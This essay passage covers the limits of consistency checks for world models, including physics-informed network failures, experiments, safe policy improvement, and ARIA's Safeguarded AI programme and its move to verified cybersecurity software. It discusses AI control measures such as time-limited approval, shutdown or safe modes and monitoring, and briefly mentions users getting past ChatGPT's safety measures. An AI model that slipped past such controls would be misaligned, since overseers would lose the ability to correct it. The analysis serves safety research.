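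Training a model to satisfy a check also makes the check less severe, because the model is then likely to pass whether or not it is accurate. Some neural networks learn to solve an equation by making its residual small, and users often treat a small residual as evidence that the solution is right. In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) tested such networks. They put a wrong coefficient into the equation before training. In one problem, a moving lid stirs the fluid in a box, and the coefficient is the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. Networks trained with a Reynolds number of 800 instead of the correct 400 had an average loss (mostly a measure of the residual) of 0.0071, lower than the 0.0088 of correctly trained networks. Yet their solutions differed from those of the correctly trained networks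 by 71%. In the worst case, with 40 instead of 100, the difference was 128%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

An equation with a wrong coefficient is not a structural constraint, because correct predictions violate it. McShannon and Dietrich also tried a real structural constraint. The fluid cannot be compressed, so as much must flow into any point as flows out. The wrongly trained networks violated this rule more than the correct networks at low Reynolds numbers and less at high ones, so the size of the violation did not reliably indicate the fault.

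Another test worked much better. The researchers recalculated each finished network's residual for a range of coefficients and found the coefficient that made it smallest. This was between 145 and 155 for networks trained with 150 but labelled 100, and between 100 and 105 for correctly trained networks. This is a severe test of whether a network solves the equation on its label, and it needs no outside data. But it can't show that the equation is the right one for a real fluid. If a modeller chose the wrong coefficient by mistake, they would both train and label the network with it, and the network would pass.

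### A gate that only rejects

The gate can be useful even if a pass certifies nothing. If a prediction breaks a true structural constraint by more than the tolerance needed for rounding and noise, something is wrong, however many other flaws the check misses. The test needs no outcome data, and it can catch gross faults, as it did in the metabolic models. If 100 of 200 models are flawed and 20% of the flawed ones pass (s = 20%), the gate removes 80 flawed models and no sound ones. If s is 96.5%, it still removes three or four.

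The danger is that people will rely more on the models that pass. Suppose each model informs the same number of decisions. If 96.5% of flawed models pass, the gate reduces the number of decisions made with flawed models by 3.5%, but this reduction disappears if people use each passing model 4% more often. If only 20% pass, use would have to increase fivefold to cancel the reduction. (This calculation leaves out the possible benefit of using sound models more.) A gate that catches few flaws is therefore harmless only if users treat a pass as very weak evidence that a model is sound, which is hard to ensure when passing is a condition of use.

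Tests of AI systems have the same asymmetry. David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, points out in the programme's original thesis that a fixed set of test questions can establish that a model has a safety problem, but that finding none gives "very little confidence" about what other questions would reveal. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI had evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

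Running the gate on each plan rather than once on the model doesn't remove the problem. In the best-of-1,000 calculation, it cut the overestimate of consumption by only 13% when the planner could replace rejected plans.

### What better evidence would cost

Adding constraints is the easiest remedy where more of them exist, and one well-chosen test can be more useful than many others. But someone has to know the constraint, and it has to be true. There may be no further constraint to add on how people respond to a policy.

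Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes its developers haven't seen measures the whole error, including the part in the null space. When McShannon and Dietrich compared their networks with a published solution for the fluid in the box, a network trained with the wrong coefficient had about twice the error of one trained with the correct coefficient in one direction of flow, and 1.7 times the error in the other. For policies, the main difficulty is that there are few outcomes to test against. If a trade model had predicted the effects of 30 past agreements acceptably well, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad predictions would still be about 10%, assuming the next agreement resembled the earlier ones. Developers who adjust a model after seeing the outcomes also need new outcomes for the next test.

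An experiment can supply the missing outcome for the action under consideration, and it need only measure the quantity on which the decision depends, but it can be expensive. Suppose 5% of women in some age group have a child each year, and a model predicts that a new benefit would raise this to 5.75%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 14,000 women in each of two groups for a year. It would also miss effects that appear only when everyone receives the benefit, such as higher rents for family homes. Some actions cannot be tested in a trial at all. For example, a country cannot change its interest rate for only half of its economy.

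A cautious system can instead act only where all the models that fit the evidence agree, which applies partial identification to the choice of action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a version called safe policy improvement, in which an agent changes its behaviour only if every plausible model predicts an improvement. This protects against undetectable errors as long as one of the models is right. Current methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings. The rule can also prevent nearly all action. The fitted ecosystem models of Lubiana Botelho and colleagues usually disagreed about the direction of an effect, so the rule would have left a manager with few predictions to act on. The models may also disagree about the consequences of doing nothing.

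The remaining option is to limit what the system may do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving it for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. By their formula, a guarantee that falls to 37% over 1,000 steps is still 95% over 50 steps. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and have a trustworthy backup ready, since just switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

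Monitoring compares predictions with events, so it can reveal errors in the null space, but only after the system has acted. That may be soon enough on a power grid, where trouble can show within seconds. But a change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect on prices, and managers of the northern cod fishery learned how heavily the fleet had been fishing only after years of heavy fishing. Limits work best for small, reversible actions with quick results. They would help little with a decision to release an organism that spreads by itself.

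For a new social policy, experiments and limits on action therefore offer more protection than a longer search for violations. The search is still worth running first, because it can catch an arithmetic mistake behind the policy's predicted benefits before anyone pays for a trial.

### Whether anyone can model a society or an organism

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, and they don't propose to trust a model because it is consistent. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, even if it satisfies every structural constraint. At Level 2, a learning system produces many candidate causal models, and people can test whether it gives enough weight to those that scientists have proposed. At Level 3, experts fully audit the causal models, and at Level 4 there is a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws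 of physics. The Level 2 test is only as good as the published models. For example, a system that gave high credence to the leading trade models of the early 1990s would have been badly wrong about NAFTA.

Critics object that biological and social systems are too complex to model well enough for guarantees. In 2022, researchers simulated one of the simplest living cells for 20 minutes of its life, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a disease can last for years. Measuring the starting conditions is also difficult. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A modeller would have to know who will read a chatbot's answer, where they will repeat it and what they already believe to predict whether it will mislead people. On this view, guarantees will cover only rough approximations of the world over short periods.

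Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being precise. If a safety specification requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees, the model only has to show that it will, without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, they argue that one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. They accept that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, and is less suitable where the result depends on individual people whose actions don't average out.

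A range can be enough to support a decision, but the range that structural constraints provide is often too wide. A guarantee based on a narrower range is only as sound as the assumptions about people's behaviour used to narrow it. Large numbers of people don't necessarily solve the problem, because people can all change their behaviour at once, for instance when they hear about an epidemic.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry about complexity. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For people, they suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the AI system to be safe under all of them. This avoids assuming knowledge that nobody has, but a set broad enough to cover what people might do may leave the system with no action it can prove acceptable.

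Their second reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That doesn't quite follow, because a system can succeed at its own plan by predicting the few things the plan depends on and correcting mistakes along the way, while a safety model has to predict the side effects. Even if an accurate model is possible, people would still need a way to recognise it, and consistency doesn't distinguish it from an inaccurate one.

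Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since an expert can dispute an assumption about fertility only after seeing it, but writing the assumption down is not evidence that it is true.

### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme planned to test these ideas on real problems. Under the original thesis, applications had to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". This meant that scientists broadly agreed on how the system worked and could measure it, and that small differences in the starting conditions would not make the predictions unreliable. Possible applications included infectious diseases, power grids and supply chains.

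In November 2025, the programme cancelled an £18 million award to a team that would have developed specialised machine learning. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and now seemed likely to produce many of the capabilities the team would have worked on anyway. According to Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, the money went to the programme's mathematical toolkit instead.

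In 2026, the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its main focus. Existing projects continued to their scheduled end. ARIA said that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that the need for guaranteed tools was most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann adds that the programme turned to making society more resilient because timely international agreement on putting verified safeguards between powerful AI and the world had become less likely. These reasons do not include biological or social systems proving impossible to model, and the new thesis still lists epidemiology and macroeconomics among possible later applications.

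In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and by October it was funding eight projects. ARIA argues that software suits this approach because an attacker who can only send data to a program has a limited number of ways in, and people could in principle describe them all. If a proof shows that the program can only behave as specified, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. Such proofs have been expensive, with about 27 person-years needed to verify seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines. ARIA hopes that AI will make the work much cheaper.

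Even for software, ARIA continues testing after a proof, because the specification may be incomplete and some of its assumptions may fail in practice. Each project works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one week for an independent team to attack it and one week to review the results. The attackers can look for faults that the specification doesn't cover, which a search for violations of the specification would miss.
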